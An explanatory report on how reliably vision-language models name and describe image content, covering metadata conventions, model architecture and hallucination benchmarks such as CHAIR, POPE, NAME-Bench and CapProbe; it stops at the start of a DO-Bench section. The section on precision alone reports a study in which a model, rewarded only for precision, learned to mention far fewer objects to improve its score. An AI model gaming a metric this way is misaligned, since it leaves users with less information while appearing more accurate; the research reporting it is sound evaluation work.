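# How reliably multimodal language models extract names and keywords from images

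## What does it mean to extract names and keywords from an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and writes text. A user can upload a photograph, ask a question about it and get a written answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on VLMs. People use them to describe pictures to blind users, tag photo archives, identify buildings and dishes, and write prompts that an image generator can use to make a similar picture.

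GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023, was an early and widely used VLM. *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports that 20% of a sample of early testers' requests asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?". The answers to these questions need to be checked in different ways, even though the questions look alike.

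### Five outputs from one picture

A photograph might show a woman walking a small white dog, a Bichon Frise, in Seattle at dusk in the rain. She is under a red umbrella, holding a paper coffee cup, and behind her stands the Space Needle, the city's observation tower. Someone could want five different pieces of text from this picture, and the photo trade has long had separate fields for most of them. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, maintains the form that photographers and picture agencies fill in, and its *Photo Metadata User Guide* gives a rule for each field.

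A description is an account of what is happening in the image. IPTC says it should cover who, what and why, and possibly where and when. It is correct if the picture supports every statement in it. "A woman walks her dog in the rain" fails this test because nothing in the photograph shows that the dog is hers.

A named entity is a particular person, place, work, brand, product or species that has its own name, so "Space Needle" counts but "tower" does not. Whether a name is correct depends on a fact about the world outside the picture. The name of something similar gets no credit, so "Taipei 101" would be wrong for the Space Needle even though both are famous tall buildings. IPTC recommends adding a unique identifier, such as one from the database Wikidata, to tell a person or place apart from others. A question can still have two right answers. IPTC separates the location shown in a picture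 from the location where the photographer stood, because someone with a telephoto lens may be across a national border from the mountain in the frame. The right output for the woman with the umbrella is no name, because only her acquaintances could recognise her.

Keywords are words or short phrases used for search and cataloguing. IPTC lets them cover both visible and abstract content, so "umbrella" and "solitude" could both be keywords. In its guide, IPTC tells cataloguers to use keywords only for what no other field can express, but elsewhere it allows people's names as keywords. An image has no single correct list of keywords. Two careful archivists would write different lists for the Seattle picture, and either could be suitable.

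Style terms describe how a picture looks or how someone made it. Some are easy to check. IPTC's guide gives examples from the news agency AFP, including "VERTICAL", which applies when the top of the image is one of its short sides. Others, such as AFP's "INSPIRING", can be checked only by whether viewers agree. Most modifiers, the terms people add to image prompts to set style, medium, lighting or finish (such as "cinematic lighting"), are more like "INSPIRING" than "VERTICAL".

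The last output is a prompt for a text-to-image model, such as Midjourney or FLUX, which generates a picture from written instructions. Finding a prompt that recreates a given image is called prompt inversion. The only real test of a prompt is the picture it produces. "Shot on 35mm film" may be false of a phone photograph and still produce the right grain, while an accurate description may produce a quite different picture. An AI-generated picture, unlike a photograph, has an original prompt to compare with, and in 2025 IPTC added a field for recording it.

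### How a model turns pixels into words

Models extract names and keywords from images in much the same steps, which the makers of open models publish in detail. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models (VLMs), divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two.

The model first cuts the image into small squares called patches. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, for example, takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

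The vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes the vectors through layers of self-attention, which update each vector with information from all the others. For example, the vector for a patch of white fur at first represents only a patch of white, but after these layers it also reflects the leg and the leash next to it.

Processing four thousand vectors takes a lot of computation, so most designs condense them. Gemma 3 averages neighbouring vectors to leave a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors, each representing an area of 56 × 56 pixels. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from China, uses a small neural network to merge each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Another learned step converts the condensed vectors into the format that the language model uses for text, and the converted vectors are called image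 tokens. They are then placed in a single sequence with the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and whatever it has already written:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | image, question) = ∏ p(tᵢ | image, question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The model picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. It produces a name the same way it produces "and" or "the", without looking up a face or a building in a database. Once it has written "behind her stands the Space", the word "Needle" is almost certain to follow, whatever the photograph shows. According to *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), training has a related weakness, because the standard objective rewards predicting the next token but doesn't reward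 preserving what the image tokens originally encoded.

Designs differ in how tightly they join vision and language. LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model, uses a small network to connect an already trained vision encoder, left unchanged, to an already trained language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes a newer design, Qwen3.5, which was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start instead of having vision added to a text-only model.

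Image resizing and missing metadata both affect which names a model can extract. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers, Claude works in patches of 28 × 28 pixels and shrinks images that exceed a limit. Older Claude models shrink a photograph of 3840 × 2160 pixels to 1456 × 819, so lettering 20 pixels tall on a shop sign ends up about 8 pixels tall. Newer ones shrink it only to 2576 × 1449. Claude also receives none of a file's metadata, and OpenAI states in its guide that its models do not process file names or metadata either. If a photographer has typed "Space Needle" into the file's IPTC metadata, the model can't use it.

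### CLIP, which scores text and does not write it

Another kind of system turns up throughout research on this subject. CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Both output vectors in the same space, as *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) summarises it. In training, CLIP processes many pictures together with their captions. The training procedure pushes the vectors of a matching picture and caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Afterwards the similarity between any image vector **u** and any text vector **v** serves as a score:

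score = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

If CLIP is given the Seattle photograph and the phrases "the Space Needle", "Taipei 101" and "a lighthouse", it returns a score for each phrase, and "the Space Needle" should score highest. But CLIP cannot produce a phrase it wasn't given. If the list contains only "Taipei 101" and "a lighthouse", one of them will still get the highest score.

Some VLMs use an image encoder from CLIP or a successor. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's own, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL use encoders from SigLIP, a successor trained with a different loss function. Researchers also use CLIP to score how well a caption fits an image, but CLIP may make the same errors as the model being tested.

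### GPT-4V and what replaced it

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, gave selected partners access from March 2023 and published its system card on 25 September 2023. One partner was Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. By September 2023 its test group had grown to 16,000 users, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI released the model to developers in general at its DevDay conference that November. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) dates the arrival of good vision models to that event.

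In the best-known early exploration, *The Dawn of LMMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) gave an early version of GPT-4V a wide range of pictures and published its answers. It named all eight celebrities in a collage. It identified the Space Needle, the Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto and a statue of the entertainer George M. Cohan in Times Square. It also recognised dishes, such as mapo tofu, and partly hidden logos. GPT-4V often added facts that the picture didn't show, such as that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair.

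To guard against memorisation, Yang and colleagues tried to use images that were not online or that dated from after April 2023, and they noted the exceptions. This makes it less likely that the model was trained on the same photograph, but does little to rule out training on thousands of others of the same landmark. They were open about picking interesting examples and warned that the abilities shown might not work consistently. They also reported almost no benchmark scores. The collection is good evidence that GPT-4V *could* name landmarks and dishes, but it doesn't show how often it did.

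According to the system card, testers found that GPT-4V missed text and symbols, combined two neighbouring labels in a diagram into a nonexistent term, and misidentified drugs from drawings of their chemical structure. It usually could not locate a photograph more precisely than the city. The released product also handled pictures of people very differently from Microsoft's early version. OpenAI trained it to refuse requests to identify people, and reported that it refused more than 98% of the time in internal tests.

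OpenAI shut down gpt-4-vision-preview, the developer version of GPT-4V, on 6 December 2024 and recommended GPT-4o in its place, according to its *Deprecations* page. In a newer edition of that page, from November 2026, OpenAI gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o's remaining general versions and names a GPT-6 model as the replacement. OpenAI's vision guide now uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples, and Anthropic's covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. Outside researchers can therefore no longer repeat the many published tests of GPT-4V through OpenAI's standard service, and GPT-4V scores from 2023 or 2024 describe a product that is no longer sold.

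### Ways to be wrong

In the Seattle example, a model might leave out the coffee cup. A reader who has only the text cannot notice this omission. The model might also give the umbrella the wrong colour or add a bicycle. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that the image does not support. A tester of the Be My Eyes app encountered one when the app very confidently listed an item that was not on the menu.

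Calling the Bichon Frise a "dog" is correct but may be too general. The right granularity, meaning how specific an answer should be, depends on what the user wants. "Dog" would be enough for a caption in a family album, but it doesn't answer "What breed of dog is in this image?", which Liang, Tian and colleagues (2024) give as a typical question for a vision-language model in *A Comprehensive Survey and Guide to Multimodal Large Language Models*.

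A model asked to name the people in a photograph may give a wrong name or refuse to answer. In July 2025 the blogger minimaxir (2025) sent the same photographs of public figures to six models. For a picture of Barack Obama, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL all gave the right name, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name anyone. For a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, Mistral's model named Zuckerberg correctly but misidentified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, his former colleague. According to minimaxir, Sandberg looks nothing like Chan but appears in many photographs with Zuckerberg.

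The models' answers varied more for a new poster for a Fantastic Four film. Gemini named all four actors in order. Llama tentatively named cast members from an older film in the series, and Qwen named the characters. Mistral listed five names for the four people.

minimaxir also submitted a portrait of himself, as someone the models should not know, and none of the six invented a name. Mistral's model replied that it could not identify people in images, although it had just named Obama. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about what a model is able to recognise. With one response per model to each of four pictures, the test shows what the errors look like and cannot say how common they are. Refusal also remains a matter of company policy: Anthropic's current guide says that Claude refuses to name people in images.

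### Precision and recall

To measure such errors, researchers usually compare the model's output with a reference list written by people. Suppose the reference list for the Seattle photograph has eight items and the model returns six.

| Reference list | Model's list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | Space Needle | match |
| woman | woman | match |
| umbrella | umbrella | match |
| rain | rain | match |
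| Bichon Frise | dog | too general |
| Seattle | – | omitted |
| coffee cup | – | omitted |
| dusk | – | omitted |
| – | bicycle | not in the picture |

Precision is the share of the items in the model's output that are correct, here 4 of 6, or 67%. Recall is the share of the expected items that the model output, here 4 of 8, or 50%. Many studies combine the two into one score, F1, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total length of the output and expected lists, here 8/14, or 57%.

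If "dog" counts as a match for "Bichon Frise", precision rises to 83%, recall to 63% and F1 to 71%, even though the model's output is the same. It is also easy to raise precision or recall alone. A model that returned only "Space Needle" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 13%, and one that returned fifty words including all eight reference items would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 16%. A refusal has zero recall and undefined precision because it returns no items, so a study that leaves refusals out of its average can make a model that often refuses look better than one that attempts an answer.

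The reference list can also be incomplete. If the model had added "leash", which is in the picture, the word would have counted as an error because it wasn't on the list. In 2023, Yang and colleagues said they avoided the existing caption benchmarks partly because GPT-4V's descriptions were much richer than the human captions meant to serve as correct answers.

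## How accurately do the models describe what is in an image?

Most of what a leading 2026 model writes about an ordinary photograph is correct. But even a detailed description leaves out much of the picture, and a long one often contains at least one mistake. These problems can look much more or less serious depending on the measure. Researchers still rely on two measures, from 2018 and 2023, that check only whether the objects in a description are in the image.

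Descriptions can go wrong in other ways. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of model-written captions, sorts mistakes into seven types. A model can name the wrong object (a cat for a dog), give it the wrong attribute (a blue car for a red one), miscount, or misread a sign. It can also get a relation wrong, such as saying a man is riding a horse when he is standing next to it, or put an object in the wrong place or facing the wrong way. Most of the models wrote mostly correct sentences, so it took a large number of sentences to collect enough mistakes for the benchmark.

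### CHAIR, which counts invented objects

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It uses COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. People have outlined and labelled objects from 80 categories, such as dog and umbrella, in these photographs and written several captions for each one.

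A script splits the model's caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms, so that "player" becomes "person". It treats "hot dog" as one item so that no dog is counted. It then compares the objects it has found with the labels and the human captions. Any object that appears in neither counts as hallucinated. This gives two scores, and lower is better for both:

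object rate (CHAIRᵢ) = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

caption rate (CHAIRₛ) = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

One of the models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench in it. The caption mentions three COCO objects (a person, a cell phone and a bench), and one is invented, so the object rate is 1/3, or 33%. The caption rate is 1/1, or 100%, because the single caption contains an invented object. A second model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which contains no invented objects, so both rates are 0%. For the two captions together, the object rate is 1/5, or 20%, and the caption rate is 1/2, or 50%.

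CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption resembles human-written ones, was higher for the caption with the bench (0.87) than for the correct one (0.54). Rohrbach and colleagues invented CHAIR for this reason. They also found that training a model directly to raise its CIDEr score often made it hallucinate more. For one model, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

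The script needs both the labels and the human captions. COCO has a label for dining tables, for example, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which have no label. Human captions leave out many objects that the labels include. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of the two, they got higher hallucination rates, which were often wrong.

### Longer descriptions get worse scores

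In the main 2018 test, between 7.4% and 17.7% of each model's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Many later, far more capable models score worse, largely because they write more.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five VLMs two prompts that mean nearly the same thing. When they asked LLaVA, the forerunner of LLaVA-1.5, to "Generate a short caption of the image", 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. With "Provide a brief description of the given image", the captions were about 40% longer and the rate rose to 62.7%. The models' ranking also changed, with LLaVA's object rate slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's on the first prompt and slightly higher on the second.

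The most extreme case is InstructBLIP, another open model from 2023. It looked like the most reliable of the five, with a caption rate under 4% on both prompts, but its answers to both were only about eight words long. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) later reported that InstructBLIP's caption rate was 3.1% when prompted for a short caption and 60.9% when prompted for a detailed description.

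Some of this is simple arithmetic. If each mention of an object has an independent chance p of being wrong, a caption with n mentions contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 5%, a caption with three mentions has a 14% chance of containing at least one hallucinated object, and a caption with twenty has a 64% chance. A high caption rate may therefore mean only that the model wrote a lot. But length does not fully explain InstructBLIP's results, because its object rate also rose, from 2.4% to 27.0%. The extra objects in its long descriptions were much less reliable than the few in its short ones. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) reports that hallucination rates rose with both the number of objects in the scene and the length of the response, for every method it compared.

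A CHAIR score means little without the prompt and the caption length, and scores from papers that used different prompts are not comparable.

### POPE, which asks yes or no

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) so that results would not depend on how a caption is parsed or how long it is. The tester asks the model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", instead of asking for a description.

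Half of the questions are about objects that are in the picture. The other half are about absent objects, which Li and colleagues chose in three ways. In the random setting, any absent object can be chosen. In the popular setting, the absent objects are the ones that appear most often in the whole collection. In the adversarial setting, they are the ones that most often appear together with the objects in the picture. If a photograph shows a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse, a question in the adversarial setting would probably be about a mouse.

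*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the common form of POPE, which uses 500 images from each of three collections and has six questions per image in each setting, for a total of 27,000 questions.

In the first results, LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the questions even in the random setting and was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. MultiModal-GPT found every object that was present, but its accuracy was only 50% because it said yes to almost everything. With 50% precision and 100% recall, its F1 score was still 67%, so F1 scores on POPE need to be read alongside the share of yes answers.

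Researchers still use both measures. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), for instance, applies CHAIR and POPE to 500 COCO photographs. But a model can do well on POPE, which asks whether a particular object is present, and still invent objects when it describes an image freely. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) took the objects mentioned in models' captions and asked the same models about each one separately. The models answered no for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented.

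### Why precision alone misleads

The object rate is the share of mentioned objects that are wrong, so a rate of 10% means a precision of 90%. A model can therefore lower its rate by mentioning fewer objects, and Nguyen and colleagues showed that a model will learn to do this.

They trained InstructBLIP by reinforcement learning, which scores the captions the model writes and makes high-scoring captions more likely. They kept the model itself fixed and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the instruction. In one version the score was precision, calculated as 1 minus the object rate. In the other it was the F1 score of the objects in the caption, which also rewards coverage and which they call the Object Consistency Score. The last two rows show the model after each kind of training. The F1 column is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

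| Training score | Precision | Recall | F1 | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 60.9% |
| 1 − object rate | 93.7% | 20.6% | 33.8% | 14.4% |
| Object Consistency Score | 93.2% | 70.2% | 80.1% | 17.8% |

The model in the middle row has the best CHAIR score of the three, but it would mention only about two of ten labelled objects in a photograph, compared with about seven for the original model. With the score that included coverage, precision rose almost as much and recall barely fell.

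Each score comes from a single training run of a 2023 model, but recall fell so far that chance is an unlikely explanation. Nguyen and colleagues also trained and tested the model on the same kind of label, so part of the gain could be specific to COCO's categories. They note that their score covers only objects, so it does not penalise a wrong colour or relation.

Coverage, the share of annotated objects that a model mentions, also matters when comparing models. Wang and Lai tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model, on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with its own list of objects. About 60% of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions contained a hallucination, against 36% of LLaVA-1.5's, because Qwen3-VL-8B described more. It mentioned 75% of the annotated objects, while LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 52%. The share of mentions that were wrong was almost the same, at 7.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.7% for LLaVA-1.5.

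Whether a complete caption is better than a correct one depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which visually impaired people differed over which they preferred.

### Not every mention is a claim

Another weakness of CHAIR, which hardly mattered for older models, is that its script matches words without regard to what the sentence means. Wang and Lai looked at its results for two models on 500 COCO photographs and removed three kinds of miscount. The script had counted the colour "orange" as the fruit, reduced "seated" and "tied" to "seat" and "tie", and counted objects described as absent, as in "no dog".

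| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 118 | 402 |
| Labelled objects mentioned | 80.1% | 78.8% |
| Hallucinations counted by the script | 431 | 440 |
| Hallucinations without the miscounts | 422 | 313 |
| Caption rate, by the script | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| Caption rate without the miscounts | 49.4% | 46.0% |

Of the 440 hallucinations that the script found in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, 127 were miscounts, compared with nine for LLaVA-1.5. Correcting these miscounts reverses the order of the two models on the caption rate. After the correction, Qwen3-VL-8B has about a quarter fewer invented objects than LLaVA-1.5, although it wrote more than three times as much text.

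Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, make a more general version of this argument. A model can mention an object without claiming that it is there, and they call such mentions non-assertive. They distinguish four kinds:

- Purpose: "a bench for people to sit on" mentions people but does not place any in the picture.
- Depiction: "a painting of a ship" is about a painting.
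- Negation: "no cars are visible" is correct when there are no cars.
- Hedging: "possibly a remote control" leaves the matter open.

NAME-Bench measures how common these are using 25,497 object mentions from captions by five open models. GPT-4o read each caption without the picture and judged whether the mention was a claim. The benchmark uses COCO's labels to determine whether the object was present. Two people rechecked 250 mentions and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of them on average. Agreement was lowest for hedges.

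In captions of randomly chosen photographs, 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5's mentions were non-assertive, meaning they did not claim an object was present, compared with 4.2% to 5.0% for the four newer models. These small percentages matter because the newer models also make far fewer real errors. Of the mentions that did claim an object was present, 28.2% were wrong for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.7% to 8.9% for the newer models.

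In their figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 50 out of 1,000 mentions are non-assertive and 950 are claims, of which 6.6%, or about 63, are wrong. CHAIR marks 49% of the non-assertive mentions (about 25) and 68% of the wrong claims (about 43) as hallucinations. So 25 of the 68 hallucinations that CHAIR reports, or 37%, are not false claims. This share is between 28% and 37% for the four newer models and about 2% for LLaVA-1.5.

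Error counts from 2023 therefore need little correction for non-assertive mentions, but those for recent models need a lot. Counts that include these mentions also understate how much models have improved. From LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR's count of hallucinations per 1,000 mentions falls roughly fourfold, from about 262 to 67. Without the non-assertive mentions, it falls sixfold, from about 256 to 43. CHAIR could also mislead developers, because a model that stopped writing "possibly" and "no cars are visible" would get a better score without becoming more accurate.

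Using a language model as the judge only partly helps. Hsu and colleagues also tested THRONE, a newer measure in which a language model decides whether a caption implies that an object exists. It handled most negations correctly but still counted more than half of the hedges and depictions as hallucinations.

There are two reasons to treat the exact percentages with care. First, whether a hedged claim counts as an error is a matter of convention. Someone who reads "possibly a bird" as a weak claim would count it as an error when there is no bird, which would make the correction smaller. Second, Hsu and colleagues used only COCO's object labels to decide what was present, while CHAIR also accepts objects from the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues had found that using labels alone inflates the rates, so some of the "wrong claims" in NAME-Bench are probably real objects that nobody labelled.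 The true error rates of the newer models may be somewhat lower than 5.7% to 8.9%, at least for captions within the tested limit of 128 tokens.

### What 80 categories leave out

CHAIR, the original version of POPE, NAME-Bench and the main training experiment by Nguyen and colleagues all use COCO's 80 object categories. None of them contains information about names.

For the Seattle photograph, CHAIR counts only four of the six items on the model's list, because only the woman, the umbrella, the dog and the bicycle belong to COCO categories. The bicycle is invented, so the object rate is 1/4, or 25%. The score would be the same if the model had written "Taipei 101" instead of "Space Needle", given the wrong colour for the umbrella, or said the woman was walking three dogs. Mistaking a poodle for a beagle wouldn't change the score either, because CHAIR's synonym list turns dog breeds into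 "dog".

The versions of POPE that use other image collections ask about more kinds of object, but they still ask only whether a kind of object is present. Researchers have had to check whole descriptions, by hand or with a long list of questions, to learn how accurately models describe colours, numbers, positions and written text.

### Errors in long descriptions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the first method in *DetailVerifyBench*. They chose 1,000 images, 200 from each of five domains, and had Gemini-3-Pro describe each in about 200 words on average. They prompted the model for facts that someone could check in the image, not for moods or guesses about the story. Annotators then checked each description against its image and corrected factual errors, changing as little of the wording as possible. Comparing the two versions shows which words were wrong. Annotators also checked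 one another's work, and the team sent back any batch with an acceptance rate below 97%.

The errors per 1,000 words in this table follow from the counts and average lengths they report.

| Images | Average length in words | Descriptions with an error | Errors | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 148 | 26% | 69 | 2.3 |
| Charts | 197 | 41% | 192 | 4.9 |
| Screenshots | 196 | 68% | 274 | 7.0 |
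| Film frames | 214 | 88% | 613 | 14.3 |
| Posters | 257 | 90% | 576 | 11.2 |

Length alone can't explain the differences between domains. Gemini-3-Pro made about six times as many errors per word on film frames as on natural scenes. The errors also differed in kind. In film frames and posters, most concerned spatial relations, such as who is standing to the left of whom. In screenshots and charts the model mainly misread text, and in natural scenes it mainly got colours and categories wrong. A model that is reliable on holiday photographs may therefore be less reliable on film posters.

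These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Wang and colleagues deliberately picked images that were likely to cause errors and tested only one model's descriptions. The annotators also earned more for a description with errors (17 yuan instead of 12), which encouraged careful checking but may also have encouraged them to flag doubtful cases. The table doesn't cover what the model left out, because the annotators corrected only what it had written.

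The errors are also hard for models to spot. Wang and colleagues gave the descriptions and images to more than a dozen models and asked them to mark the wrong words. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, reached an F1 score of 0.13, and a preview version of Gemini-3-Pro, checking descriptions that Gemini-3-Pro had written, reached 0.10. When the team planted errors in corrected descriptions, the best score was 0.66. Models' own mistakes therefore appear much harder to find than planted ones, and tests that rely on planted errors may overstate how well models detect real ones.

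### How much the leading models cover

The newest broad comparison, *CapProbe*, measures both the correctness and the coverage of image descriptions. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote a long list of questions about each picture and checked how many a reader could answer from the description alone.

They divided 346 images into 1,868 regions, including background such as sky and walls. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote structured notes on every region, and together with GPT-5.5 it turned the notes into multiple-choice questions. Three annotators reviewed all the questions in about 200 hours, roughly 28 seconds per question. The final set has 25,650 questions, or 74 per image. Each model under test received the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." A language model, Qwen3-32B, then used only the description to answer the questions, with the option to reply that the description did not contain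 the answer.

This gives three figures, and the third is the product of the other two:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

accuracy when answered = correct answers / questions answered

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy when answered

The comparison does not include GPT-4V, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. The oldest model in it is GPT-4V's replacement, GPT-4o.

| Model | Released | Length in tokens | Coverage | Accuracy when answered | Overall accuracy |
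|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Nov 2025 | 409 | 59.4% | 92.7% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 348 | 56.9% | 93.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | June 2026 | 433 | 67.7% | 93.2% | 63.1% |

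When a model's description answers a question, the answer is right between 92.7% and 94.5% of the time for all thirteen models tested, including a small open one and one from 2024. The models differ in how much they describe. For a typical picture with 74 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's description gives about 51 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and leaves 19 or 20 questions open. GPT-4o ranks first on precision alone, but its description gives about 25 right answers and one or two wrong ones, and leaves 47 questions open.

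Length explains only part of the gap in coverage. Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model, covered about as much as Qwen3-VL-8B (59.9%) in 303 tokens instead of 409. A model with a low coverage score may also have recognized details that it left out. GPT-5.5 writes short descriptions by default, and the test did not include follow-up questions.

The absolute figures depend heavily on the language model that reads the descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy was 43% with a smaller reader, Qwen3-8B, and 78% with Llama-3.1-8B. The difference comes mainly from how readily each reader guesses when the description doesn't contain the answer. The three models that Huang and colleagues checked in this way stayed in the same order, so the scores are more useful for ranking models than for measuring how accurate any of them is. The 6% or 7% of wrong answers also includes mistakes by the reader as well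 as mistakes in the descriptions.

Another reason for caution about Gemini's lead is that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes behind all the questions, which may therefore favour the kinds of detail it tends to mention. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and have not yet tested for it with questions from an unrelated model. The comparison only covers models up to June 2026 and does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

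All the models did worst on questions about counts, camera features such as viewpoint and framing, and attributes such as colour, shape and material. Questions that a model's description left unanswered counted as failures, so these results do not show whether a model miscounted the cups on a table or just wrote "several cups". The models did better on the overall scene and on recognising what kind of thing a region shows, such as a sedan or an oak tree. Recognition here does not include identifying a particular person or building.

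## Why do they describe things that are not there?

Researchers have proposed four main causes of invented detail. The rest of the scene may make an absent object seem likely. The model may have no word for what is in the picture. The vision encoder may lose a detail before the language model receives it. The text so far, including the model's own earlier sentences, may lead the model to choose a next word that doesn't match the image. A wrong caption rarely shows which cause produced it, so the useful experiments change either the picture or the text and measure how the answer changes.

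### Objects that the scene makes likely

Baseball players in the field usually wear a glove. A model trained on many photographs of them could answer yes to "Is there a baseball glove in the image?" without using the part of the image that shows the player's hand. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Seeing without Looking* by removing the object the question asks about.

They started with questions from POPE, the yes-or-no test, and kept only those where the object was in the photograph. Software located the object and traced its outline. The researchers then blacked out only the object's pixels, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had Gemini 3 replace the object with something unrelated. The table shows how often seven open models still said the object was there.

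| Model | Original photo | Object's pixels blackened | Rectangle blackened | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | – |

The high figures for blackened pixels are weaker evidence than they look, because a black patch in the shape of a glove, at the end of an arm, is still a good clue, and a person might say yes too. The rectangle also hides the outline, and the yes rate drops by another 10 to 31 points, but someone could still reasonably guess that it covers a glove. Replacement is the fairest test because the right answer is no, and the models said yes for 27% to 63% of the objects. Some of those answers could be correct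 if the photograph contained a second glove that the software had missed.

Lan and colleagues also damaged whole pictures. With 75% of the image blackened, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. With no image at all, it fell to 50–57%, which is close to guessing. The models therefore do use the picture, but they often need only fairly coarse information from it.

A yes-or-no score hides part of the effect. Lan and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each model leaned towards yes:

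Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If Δ falls from 5 to 1, the probability of yes, counting only yes and no, falls from 99% to 73%, but yes is still the more likely answer. Removing or replacing the object lowered Δ, but Δ generally stayed well above its value with no image, so both the object and its surroundings had contributed to the yes.

Most of the models also rarely chose "unknown" when it was offered as an answer. With heavy noise added to the pictures, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 78%, Molmo 16%, and the other four models 3% or less. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it.

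The evidence on the leading commercial models is more extreme but less direct. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, and some descriptions included number plates and expiry dates. The models had only the question to suggest what the missing picture showed. However, a missing picture is unusual, and these results don't show how often the same models add an object to a photograph they have received.

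### DO-Bench, which separates poor vision from suggestion

A model may answer that there is no surfboard in a picture of a kitchen that contains one. The surfboard may be too small or too hidden for the model to detect, or the model may have detected it and still answered no because surfboards don't belong in kitchens. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to tell such cases apart.

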